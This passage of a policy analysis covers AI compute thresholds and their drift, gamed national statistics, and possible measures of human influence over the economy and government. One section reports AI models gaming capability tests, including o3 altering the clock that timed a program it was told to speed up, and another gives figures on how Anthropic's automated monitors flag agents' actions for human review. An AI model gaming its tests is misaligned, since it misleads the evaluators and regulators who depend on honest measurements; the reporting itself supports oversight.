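Heim and Koessler consider compute hard to game because a developer that cuts it gets a weaker model. But a developer just above a threshold can drop below it with very little loss in performance. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Cutting a training run from 1.2 × 10^25 operations to 10^25 would therefore raise the error by less than 1%. A developer far enough above the threshold to need a tenfold cut would raise the error by about 12%, which on the same formula is about half the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

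Companies also stay just below other thresholds. Many French labour rules begin at 50 employees, and France has far more firms with 49 employees than with 50. Those firms are reporting their size truthfully, as a developer that trimmed its training run would be reporting its compute. A regulator that uses the compute threshold to pick out the largest models loses little if a few developers stop just short of it.

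Changes of method are harder to deal with, because Heim and Koessler's argument assumes a given architecture and training algorithm. The law also has to define which computing counts as training, and anything outside the definition does not count toward the threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites research that identified several ways to get a very capable model while staying below a training threshold. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, an outside study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) warn that every definition rewards designs that comply on paper, which could make counting training compute "a perpetual regulatory challenge". They would count all computing that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, and allow exceptions only on stated criteria.

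Heim and Koessler regard more efficient methods as natural progress rather than circumvention. That is fair for methods that the whole field adopts, but a regulator who sees only the result can't easily tell progress from evasion. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. This would flag both developers that lied about their compute and developers that had made a genuine discovery.

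No regulator seems to have publicly accused a developer of evading a compute threshold. This is weak evidence that no developer has evaded one, since the rules are new and officials have barely begun to check.

### When the AI model does the cheating

The model being tested may itself game a capability test. When METR measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended on how METR treated attempts in which the model had passed without properly doing the task.

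| Treatment of the cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Left out, presumably | 71 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and the tasks are the same. METR had few long tasks, so a few attempts could greatly change the top end of the curve. The two larger figures are also far above 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable. METR did not treat the June results as robust.

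METR had already reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks. In one case, it was asked to make a program run faster and altered the clock that timed it.

A rule that covered models with horizons above 40 hours would include GPT-5.6 Sol on two of these readings and exclude it on the third. It isn't obvious which reading a legislator should use. Someone deciding whether to give the model a week's work would count a faked result as a failure, but a safety regulator might worry more about a model that can cheat on its tests than about one that fails them without cheating. The rule has to specify the reading, because otherwise a developer could pick the number that suits it.

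### Deficits, rankings and growth rates

Official statistics have been gamed for longer, usually by governments that gain from a better figure. To adopt the euro, a country had to keep its deficit to 3% of GDP or show that it was close to doing so. Greece was admitted on figures that it later had to correct, and the corrections continued after it joined in 2001.

| Year | Greece's earlier figure for its deficit | Revised figure |
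|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1.8% of GDP | 3.4% |
| 2003 | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| 2008 | 5.0% | 7.7% |
| 2009 | 3.7% | 12.5%, and later 15.4% |

In 1999 and 2003 the earlier deficit figure was below the 3% limit and the revised one was above it. Greece had left out military spending, among other things, and had overestimated the surplus of its social security funds. The 2009 revision was partly due to honest error, because the 3.7% was a planned figure from that spring and the economy then shrank. EU rules at the time also allowed some of the accounting, including a 2001 currency swap with the bank Goldman Sachs that took about €2.4 billion off Greece's reported debt.

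Outsiders later found a hint of the problem using only the published numbers. In many collections of real figures, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. Bernhard Rauch and colleagues (2011) tested the economic data that EU governments had reported for 1999 to 2009, and Greece's data deviated most from this pattern. An unusual pattern of digits doesn't prove fraud, but it could have helped Eurostat decide which data to check first.

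The World Bank's Doing Business index, which ranked as many as 190 countries by how easy their rules made it to run a firm, was gamed from outside and inside. Governments made the ranking itself a target. In 2012 President Vladimir Putin ordered that Russia rise from 120th to 20th by 2018, and it reached 28th in the 2020 edition. India climbed from 142nd to 63rd in five years, helped by reforms in Delhi and Mumbai, the only two Indian cities the index covered. Faster permits help firms in Delhi, but a 79-place rise suggested a change across a country of more than a billion people.

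Staff at the Bank also altered the data, which raised China from 85th to 78th in the 2018 edition. A law firm's 2021 investigation blamed pressure from senior leaders. When the changes were made, the Bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time, disputed the findings about her. In the 2020 edition, which the investigation also covered, Azerbaijan should have ranked 28th instead of 34th. The Bank abandoned the index in September 2021.

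Luis Martínez (2022) used satellite images to look for exaggeration in a much larger set of countries. A growing economy usually gives off more light at night, and finance ministries don't control the satellites that measure it. Martínez compared changes in light with changes in reported GDP for 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. The same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported GDP where the government was more authoritarian. He concluded that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by as much as 35%.

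At that rate, a country that really grew by 4% a year would report 5.4%. After 20 years, its official GDP would be about 31% larger than its actual GDP.

Martínez found that differences between autocracies and other countries, such as how much lighting their industries need, did not explain the gap. It came mainly from investment and government spending, which outsiders find hard to check. The gap also appeared once countries had become too rich to qualify for the World Bank's cheapest loans, and so no longer had a reason to look poor. The method estimates an average, so it can't prove that any one government lied. But the results suggest that even GDP, one of the most successful social statistics, is less reliable where nobody can safely contradict the government.

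### How training compute drifts

Compute has a different weakness, because the same amount trains a better model every year. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. In January 2025 Dario Amodei guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which would halve the compute needed every six months.

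The rate at which efficiency improves may depend on the size of the model. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested many of the main innovations on small models and reviewed published results for others. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a hundredfold improvement between 2012 and 2023, while Ho and colleagues' method implied an improvement of about 22,000-fold. Much of the difference came from a change of architecture whose advantage grows with scale. Efficiency may therefore have improved much faster for the large models that compute thresholds cover than for small ones.

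One pair of models shows how far drift can go in a few months. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before DeepSeek-V3, took 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations, more than eleven times as many as V3 took. DeepSeek reported that V3 did better on most of the benchmarks it tried. The EU threshold lies between the two models' training compute, so the law presumes systemic risk for Llama but not for V3.

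The other source of drift is that developers now use more compute after the main training run, part of it for later stages of training. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used about 20% of its compute in these stages, and say they would probably not have expected this a year earlier. In July 2025 xAI indicated that Grok 4 had used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, as for its initial training. Compute used in these later stages still counts under the EU's definition.

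Training compute doesn't include the compute spent on using a model, which engineers call inference. A model can use more compute at this stage by writing out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or by trying a problem many times and choosing the best attempt. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested an early version of o3 on a set of visual puzzles. The model scored 75.7% at one setting and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute per puzzle, although its training compute was the same in both tests.

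Training compute has also stopped rising with every new model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than the older GPT-4.5. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that a training cutoff may miss the source of such a model's abilities unless lawyers interpret the AI Act's wording quite broadly. Ansari found that the EU threshold, Biden's order and the UK's emerging framework all attach duties to training but not to inference. In his hypothetical example, an ability would take 10^26 training operations in one design but only 10^24 in another that does more computation when people use it.

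Inference compute would be an awkward basis for a threshold. A developer plans a training run once, but the compute used to produce an answer depends on the user, the task and the budget, and can change the day after release.

### More models above the same number

Drift lets some capable models stay below a threshold, but growing training compute pushes many others above it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the growth in frontier training compute at a factor of 350 million over 13 years, or a doubling roughly every six months.

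In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above the EU threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass it in the coming months.

| Forecast, both from 2025 | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, for 2026 | | About 10 |
| Kumar and Manning, for the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |
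| Epoch AI, for 2030 | | More than 200 |

Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning also forecast the effect of a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator could plan its staff around that number, whereas either fixed threshold would cover more new models each year than the year before.

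### Hooker's critique and the first-filter reply

Sara Hooker, who led the research laboratory of the AI developer Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a July 2024 essay. Cohere summarised it in a policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). She argued that compute is an unreliable guide to capability, because better data, architecture and refinement after training can all make a model more capable without much more compute. She also argued that capability is an unreliable guide to risk, because a model's danger depends on what is in its data, what safety work its developer did and where people use it.

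The primer lists several small models that outperform much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, beat the older Falcon 180B. But these comparisons are of size, and a small model can be trained on much more text, which takes more compute. By the usual formula, training took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations for Falcon and about 7 × 10^23 for Llama. The Llama model was 22 times smaller but used only about five times less compute. The example still supports Hooker's point, but less strongly than the difference in size suggests.

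Cohere also complained that no existing model was likely to meet the thresholds, so they would miss present harms and leave smaller models with less scrutiny than they deserved. The first part of this complaint no longer holds, because dozens of models have since passed 10^25. Cohere also had a commercial interest, since it sold smaller models than its largest rivals and would have gained if lawmakers had looked elsewhere for risk. Its primer suggests thresholds that change over time, clearer rules for counting compute, and other measures alongside it.

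Heim and Koessler concede much of this, but think Hooker's essay misjudges the purpose of the thresholds. A first filter doesn't have to be right about every model, because later tests will show which ones are harmless. They compare it to how the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses a polluted site. The agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set value, and carries out a full assessment only if it does.

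The filter argument deals better with false alarms than with missed models. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer pays for some unnecessary tests. If a dangerous model stays below it, nobody tests it or discovers the error. The EU can designate such a model under its annex, but somebody has to notice it first. Drift makes missed models more common, and the filter argument alone doesn't solve that.

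Erben and colleagues therefore defend using compute only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than to track a fixed level of capability. Developers have tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models, so the largest training runs should still usually produce the most advanced ones. A rule with this purpose needs a threshold that changes over time.

### Which way to move the threshold

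A regulator should lower the threshold as methods improve if it wants to keep catching the same abilities, but raise it if it wants to keep catching the leaders. The two thresholds soon end up far apart. Suppose that in 2023 the threshold was 10^25 and the largest run was 2 × 10^25, that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, and that the largest run grows fourfold a year.

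| Purpose | Threshold three years later |
|---|---|
| Catch every model as able as a 10^25 model of 2023 | About 4 × 10^23 |
| Leave the number alone | 10^25 |
| Catch models within a factor of ten of the largest run | About 1.3 × 10^26 |

The highest of these is about 300 times the lowest. On the same assumptions, the largest run would be about 1.3 × 10^27, close to the figure David Sacks gave for leading models when he attacked the 10^25 threshold. He and Anthropic would have to agree on what the threshold was for before they could settle that argument.

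One reason to raise the compute threshold is that society may learn to cope with an ability that was once dangerous, for instance by using AI to defend computer networks. Heim and Koessler make this point, as do Erben and colleagues. Another reason is that a regulator can examine only so many models. Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26.

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the official text as it stood on 27 July 2026, says that the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the AI Act's threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It mentions improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons but does not say whether the threshold should go up or down. The Act elsewhere defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance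 of AI Compute* notes that there is no formula for adjusting it automatically.

The Commission has been slow to use this power. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states that September on updating the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and a way for providers to rebut the presumption. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note listing a threshold review among the Commission's priorities for the year. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April. The text of 27 July kept the original 10^25.

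Its caution is understandable, since raising the number would free some companies from their duties and please two powerful governments. But leaving the number unchanged is also a decision, because the rule covers more models every month.

American drafters made similar arrangements. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that Biden's order left revision of its compute threshold to the Secretary of Commerce, and that SB 1047 gave this task to California's Government Operations Agency. The order's threshold of 10^26 operations was meant to apply only until the Secretary defined something better. The Secretary never did, and later bills copied the temporary figure. SB 53 asks a state department to recommend updates every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to pass them.

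Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year to check how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how fast efficiency is rising. They warn that developers could game these reviews too, by scheduling their training around a known timetable or disclosing selected information to influence the new threshold.

A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would need no review, but it would lose some of the early warning that makes compute attractive as a measure. To tell whether the rule applied, a developer would have to know how much compute its rivals had used, which they keep secret. Erben and colleagues suggest tying the threshold to the overall trend in frontier compute instead, which an office could publish in advance.

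The EU's Digital Services Act offers a simpler precedent. The Commission must adjust the Act's threshold of 45 million users if the EU's population changes by 5% or more, so that the threshold stays at a tenth of the population. The Act specifies in advance what will cause a revision and how to calculate the new number.

### Revising on a timetable

National accounts also go out of date, and statisticians routinely revise them. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis updates its GDP figures every September and makes a larger revision about every five years. In 2013 it began counting research and development, and the creation of films and books, as investment. Together with other changes, this raised GDP for 2012 by about 3.6%. The bureau announced the change well beforehand and recalculated its figures back to 1929 so that the new definition would not look like sudden growth.

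Nigeria's GDP estimates became outdated without regular revisions. Until 2014 its statisticians calculated GDP from the structure of the economy in 1990, when the country had almost no mobile phones and its film industry had barely started. When they switched to the economy's structure in 2010, estimated GDP for 2013 rose by 89%, and Nigeria overtook South Africa as Africa's largest economy. Nobody had cheated, but the old method had made government debt as a share of GDP look nearly twice as high as it was.

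Announcing a timetable for revisions also protects the people who make them from suspicion. Doing Business changed its methods often, and in January 2018 the World Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, apologised to Chile because such changes had caused most of its fall in the ranking. Chile's position had worsened under a left-wing president and improved under a conservative one, which made people suspect political motives. The suspicion had already done harm by the time an outside review found no evidence of manipulation.

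A regulator that redefined training compute could copy the bureau by recalculating the totals for older models and publishing the old and new figures together for a while. It would need the original records, so the duty to keep them would have to begin before anyone knew the next definition.

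## Candidate measures of human influence over the economy

Labour's share of income is one candidate measure of human influence, and national accounts contain decades of data on it. No comparable data exist on how often an AI system, rather than a person, makes a company's decisions.

An indicator of human influence over the economy must show whether production still depends on people's work, spending and decisions. In a bakery, bakers make the bread, customers pay for it, and an owner decides whether to open a second shop. If machines baked the bread, other companies' software bought it and an AI system planned the expansion, GDP could be just as high. People might also lose one kind of influence and keep the others, so measuring only one could mislead.

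Development researchers study a related idea, agency. *Agency for Sustainable Development* (Patil and Rovenskaya, 2024), a report for the UN Development Programme, defines economic agency as the pursuit of material wants beyond basic needs. Patil and Rovenskaya consider it easier to measure than people's ability to affect social and political life. But someone who lives comfortably on a state payment can satisfy many material wants and still have little say over what the economy produces.

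### The proposed metrics

Kulveit and colleagues suggest five economic metrics, though they don't work out how to calculate them.

| Proposed metric | Existing data | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | Official statistics in most countries | Many things besides AI change it |
| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | No official series | The accounts record AI as an asset or a purchased service |
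| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | None | Defining "mainly" |
| AI spending that nobody supervises | Payment records, in part | Defining supervision |
| Distribution of wealth between AI-heavy industries and those that rely on people | Company accounts and share prices | Sorting companies into the two groups |

AI's share of GDP has no obvious definition, though it sounds like the most direct of these measures. Suppose a bank replaces clerks who cost $6 million a year with an AI service that costs $2 million, and its sales stay the same. The $6 million that went to workers now goes to companies, with $4 million added to the bank's profit and $2 million paid to the AI company. AI's contribution could be the $2 million that the bank pays or the $6 million of work that the service replaces. If competition then cut the price to $200,000, the first figure would fall by 90%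 even though AI was doing the same work.

A count of decisions would have the same weakness as New York City's hiring law, which applies only if an employer gives a tool's output enough weight. Spending is easier to check because banks and card companies hold matching records. Visa and Mastercard began building systems in 2025 that can identify purchases by AI agents, so someone could eventually count those purchases without relying on buyers' own reports.

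Supervision is harder to identify from a payment record. A person might tell an agent to reorder the cheapest printer paper every month, never look at the payments, and still get exactly what they wanted. A manager who approves 400 invoices an hour is supervising in name only. Automated systems carried out much of the world's share trading long before chatbots existed, often on instructions from people who had decided what to buy. A simple count of unsupervised transactions would have treated all of those trades as lost human influence.

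### How to calculate labour's share

Labour's share of income is

labour income / value added

Value added is what a business sells minus what it buys from other businesses, and the total across the economy is roughly GDP. Labour income includes wages and employers' contributions to pensions and insurance. Most of the remaining value added goes to the owners of companies, land and equipment.

Self-employed people make the calculation harder. A plumber who works alone doesn't pay herself a wage, so no record separates what she earns for her work from the return on her van and tools. Statisticians call the total "mixed income" and have to decide how much of it to count as labour income.

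Take an invented economy with value added of 10,000, wages of 5,500 and mixed income of 1,000.

| Mixed income counted as labour | Labour income | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,500 | 55% |
| Two-thirds | 6,167 | 61.7% |
| All | 6,500 | 65% |

Two-thirds is a common convention because it is close to labour's share in the rest of many economies. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics instead assumes that self-employed people earn as much per hour as employees. If the invented economy had 100 employees earning 55 each and 20 self-employed people working the same hours, this method would assign the self-employed 1,100 in labour income. That is more than they earned in total, so the income from their capital, such as the plumber's tools, would appear negative. Labour's share would be 66%.

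The way the bureau treats the self-employed affects the trend in its published labour share as well as the level. In 2013 the economists Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin found that it accounted for about a third of the decline.

The bureau put labour's share in American business outside farming at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its series began in 1947. By its earlier estimates, the share averaged about 64% from 1947 to 2000. The International Labour Organization's worldwide estimate fell much less, from 53.0% in 2014 to 52.4% in 2024.

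Kulveit and colleagues cite a different American series, in which labour's share has stayed around 60% for over a century. Such series cover the whole economy, including government, and statisticians value government output largely by what government pays its staff. A senator could therefore describe labour's share as falling steeply or as stable, depending on which series she cited.

### What else changes labour's share

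Much of the American decline came before modern AI. By 2010 the bureau's figure had already dropped below 58%, and economists have offered several explanations:

- Elsby and his colleagues pointed to companies moving labour-intensive production abroad.
- Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman attributed about half of a worldwide decline to cheaper machinery and computers, which gave companies a reason to use fewer workers.
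- David Autor and colleagues found that sales had shifted towards very large, profitable companies that spend a smaller part of their income on staff.
- Others blame weaker unions.

Accounting changes also affect labour's share of GDP. If wages stay the same, an upward revision to GDP as large as the American one of 2013 lowers a labour share of 60% to 57.9%. Irish GDP grew by about 26% in 2015, largely because multinational companies had moved patents and other assets to Ireland. Labour's share fell sharply, although Irish workers had not become much less necessary.

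Recessions can push up labour's share of income, because profits often fall faster than wages. AI companies can also raise it by paying their own staff extremely well. A researcher with a pay package of $100 million adds as much to labour income as 2,000 people earning $50,000 each, so the share could stay stable while ordinary workers lose a large amount of income.

A falling share doesn't have to make workers poorer either. If value added in the invented economy doubled to 20,000 and wages rose from 5,500 to 7,000, workers would earn 27% more while their share fell from 55% to 35%. Kulveit and colleagues call a similar outcome relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but gradually lose economic influence.

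A fixed threshold for labour's share would therefore produce many false alarms. A fall could still justify investigating its causes, especially if it was largest in the occupations and industries that used AI most.

### What it means for AI to "lead"

A more direct measure is how much work people hand over to AI. The most detailed figures come from an AI developer, Anthropic, whose *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

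The first measurement is a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that starts at AL0, for work done without AI. At AL3, AI collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, no person is involved.

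Anthropic used its own models to rate records of its work, including Slack messages, on the scale. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above in August, and none of the work measured was at AL5. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate work done by AI is risky.

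The 26% describes who does the work, not who controls it. A builder may do almost all the work on a new house, but the owner approves the plans and can stop the job. Anthropic's June report *When AI builds itself* makes a similar distinction between junior employees, who carry out tasks that others have specified, and the most senior ones, who decide which problems are worth working on. Claude was still much weaker at choosing goals. A measure of who chooses the goals would track human influence more closely than the index does, and AI's share would probably be much lower.

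The opposite mistake is to assume that people remain in control because a definition includes the word "supervises". Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which reached a person.

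Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per 1,000 were flagged. If the two reports describe the same flags, the system reviewed 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people saw about one in every one to two million through this channel. Employees presumably also checked many results in their ordinary work, but these figures don't show how many, or how often those checks changed anything.

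METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, drew on internal data and interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's conclusions that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. Anthropic told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working fully autonomously.

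In informal polls and interviews, employees using the strongest internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This could be consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress if their work had other bottlenecks, or they may have overestimated the effect. Neither figure measures control, since a person could become far more productive with AI while still making all the important decisions.

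METR had unusually deep access, but it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. So outside researchers can't yet compare one laboratory's 26% with a rival's figure.

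Two other proposals could make such comparisons easier. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes several metrics, including how researchers divide their time, how often AI systems subvert oversight, and capital's share of AI research spending. Capital's share is the counterpart of labour's share, measured here within one activity. If a laboratory spent $4 billion on researchers and $6 billion on computing one year, then $5 billion and $15 billion the next, capital's share would rise from 60% to 75%. The laboratory would also have hired more researchers or paid them more, so the increase alone couldn't show that AI had replaced anyone.

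Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposes a standard list of the tasks in AI research, modelled on the US government's database of occupations. It suggests sorting records of AI use into categories such as writing an experiment's code and deciding which experiment to run next. If companies reported each category separately, outsiders could see whether AI was taking over decisions as well as labour.

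AI research is a special case because the companies doing it also build the tools and are unusually keen to use them. The same trend may reach accountants or hospital managers much later. Anthropic published broader data in September 2025, finding that 77% of businesses' uses of Claude through its programming interface followed patterns of automation, compared with about half of the uses on its chat website. But the 77% is a share of Claude use, so it doesn't measure how much of their total work those businesses had handed over, which could be a tenth or almost none.

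### Surveys of AI use by firms

Official surveys can measure the share of firms that use AI, because they also cover firms that don't. Eurostat found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The figure was 42% in Denmark and about 5% in Romania.

The US Census Bureau surveys a large sample of businesses every two weeks. Until late 2025 it asked whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and around 10% said yes. It then began asking whether they used AI in any business function, and the figure rose to more than 17%. If a researcher joined the two series, AI adoption would appear to jump within weeks, although much of the jump came from the new wording.

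These surveys are good at measuring how widely AI has spread but much less useful for measuring influence, because they count a firm where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one where an AI system sets every price. Counting employees at firms that use AI would give large companies more weight but wouldn't distinguish between those two cases.

Eurostat also asks businesses what kind of AI they use. One of its categories combines AI that automates workflows with AI that assists in decision-making, but a measure of human influence would need to separate the two. Eurostat could add a few questions about whether AI sets prices, chooses suppliers or rejects job applicants, and whether a person has to approve the result before it takes effect. Firms would still have to judge their own practices, but they would have less reason to hide the answers from a statistical office, which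 is bound by confidentiality rules, than from a regulator.

Even a truthful answer may describe a choice that managers cannot reverse. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to punish companies that insist on close human oversight. A manager could have the legal power to overrule an AI system but know that doing so often would put the company out of business. Asking how often people changed the system's decisions could help detect this, but a low number could also mean the decisions were good.

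### Owners and consumers

People could keep some economic influence even after their wages became unimportant. They could own the companies that used AI and receive the profits, or governments could tax those profits and pay everyone an income. In both cases, companies would still have a reason to make what people wanted to buy.

Ownership currently gives most people little influence. The richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of the shares held by households, so a shift of income from wages to profits would mostly benefit that tenth. Owning shares also doesn't guarantee control. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but has about 61% of the votes, because his shares carry extra voting rights. People who save through a pension fund usually leave voting to its managers. An indicator of ownership would need to record who can vote as well as who receives the profits.

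Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that owning capital doesn't preserve power during rapid technological growth. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison is limited because a landowner's wealth was tied to particular fields, while someone with a broad share fund owns part of many industries and acquires stakes in new companies as they join the market. But the fund would buy in late if AI companies grew enormously before selling shares to the public.

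Consumer spending is the other channel, and it accounts for about 70% of GDP in the United States. A large, lasting fall in that share could mean that companies were producing mainly for one another's AI systems, but it could also have ordinary causes. Household consumption is only about 40% of GDP in China, where saving and investment have long been unusually high, and a boom in building data centres would lower the American share even if people later used everything those centres produced.

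The spending total also overstates how much consumers decide, because US statisticians include medical care that government programmes pay for and the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves for living in their own homes. The total doesn't show who is spending, either. If a tenth of households did most of the buying, companies would mainly serve those households, but consumption's share of GDP could stay at 70%.

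People who live on redistributed profits depend on whoever sets the payments. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents an annual dividend from a state fund built from oil revenue. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment roughly in half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends, but legislators have still usually paid less than the old formula would give. Residents' income from the fund depends on their political influence, and they cannot directly defend it through their work.

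### Income and bargaining power

A basic objection to labour's share as a measure is that people can receive income without having influence. A retired investor may have a large income and no effect on what any company does, and a well-paid employee may spend all day approving an AI system's recommendations. If companies kept every such employee at full pay, labour's share wouldn't change, even if the AI systems were in effect making the decisions.

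The best reply is that labour income is partly evidence that companies depend on workers. Companies usually pay people because they need their work, and those people can threaten to withhold it. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers stopped work at US ports from Maine to Texas. They made up roughly one in 3,500 American workers, but they handled much of the country's trade. After three days they had an offer of a 62% pay rise over six years, and the final contract also restricted automation.

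The example supports the link between work and influence but weakens the case for using income to measure that influence. The dockworkers had power because they were hard to replace in the short term, yet their wages are a very small share of national labour income. AI could also reduce workers' bargaining power before it reduces their pay. An employer that could replace its staff within a month might not need to, because the staff would know this and ask for less.

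A closer measure would be how much production continues when people stop working. For every large strike, a labour ministry could record what share of normal output the employer maintained and how much of that came from AI or other machines. If strikes once stopped nearly all traffic at ports and later stopped only a tenth, dockworkers would have lost influence even if their wages had not fallen. The main weakness is that strikes are rare and workers choose when to hold them. Workers who know that machines can replace them may never strike, so there would be the least data on those who had lost the most power.

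## Candidate measures of human influence over government

If taxpayers stopped paying or soldiers ignored orders, ministers would have to bargain with them, as employers do with strikers. Citizens rarely do this, because they can also influence the government by voting, complaining and working in it.

Indicators could measure whether policy follows what citizens want, whether the state depends on them, or whether officials really make the decisions they sign. The same government could score high on one measure and low on another. An autocracy could pay for popular policies with oil money, and a democracy funded by income tax could let software decide who receives benefits.

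Kulveit and colleagues propose to track only some of this.

| Question | Possible measure | On their list? |
|---|---|---|
| Does policy follow what citizens want? | How often changes with strong public support become law | Yes, as the effectiveness of democratic mechanisms |
| Does the state depend on citizens? | Share of public revenue raised from taxing work | No |
| Do officials really decide? | Share of a computer's mistakes that officials catch | In part, as the role of AI in law, policy and security |

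The paper's list surprisingly omits dependence, even though much of its argument about states rests on it. The list also includes the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand the law. Anyone can count the words in a statute, but a longer law isn't necessarily harder to understand.

Patil and Rovenskaya advise against combining different kinds of agency into one indicator. They would present numbers alongside descriptions, which would suit a reader better than a legislator looking for a threshold.

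### Whether policy follows public opinion

In 2014, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known US study of this question. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed policy change. They estimated support for each change among people in the middle of the income distribution ("average citizens") and at the 90th percentile ("economic elites"). They also scored the positions of 43 interest groups and recorded whether the government made the change within four years.

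They then fitted a regression, which estimates how strongly the outcome moves with each group's views while holding the other groups' views constant. Bashir (2015), who later challenged the study, reprints the coefficients. A higher coefficient means a stronger link between that group's views and the outcome.

| Whose views | Each group considered alone | All three considered together |
|---|---|---|
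| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

On these estimates, a change had about an 18% chance of adoption when 20% of the elite supported it and about a 45% chance when 80% did. Support among average citizens made almost no difference. Gilens and Page concluded that these citizens had "little or no independent influence".

They did not claim that average citizens always lose, since the two income groups usually want the same things. In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, a reply to a critic, Gilens distinguishes a group's influence over policy from whether it gets the policies it wants. The same distinction applies to AI, because an automated government could spend years giving people what they wanted, and they would discover their lack of influence only when they wanted something else.

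### The rebuttals

The finding was unexpected because, as *When Do the Rich Win* points out, a government that responds to voters should pay particular attention to those in the middle.

Bashir argued that Gilens and Page's method could not support their conclusion. The opinions of the two income groups had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. It is hard to separate the effects of such closely correlated variables with regression. Bashir generated artificial data in which average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the elite. The method still estimated the citizens' coefficient at essentially zero in over 20% of trials. Gilens disputed the simulation in a published reply.

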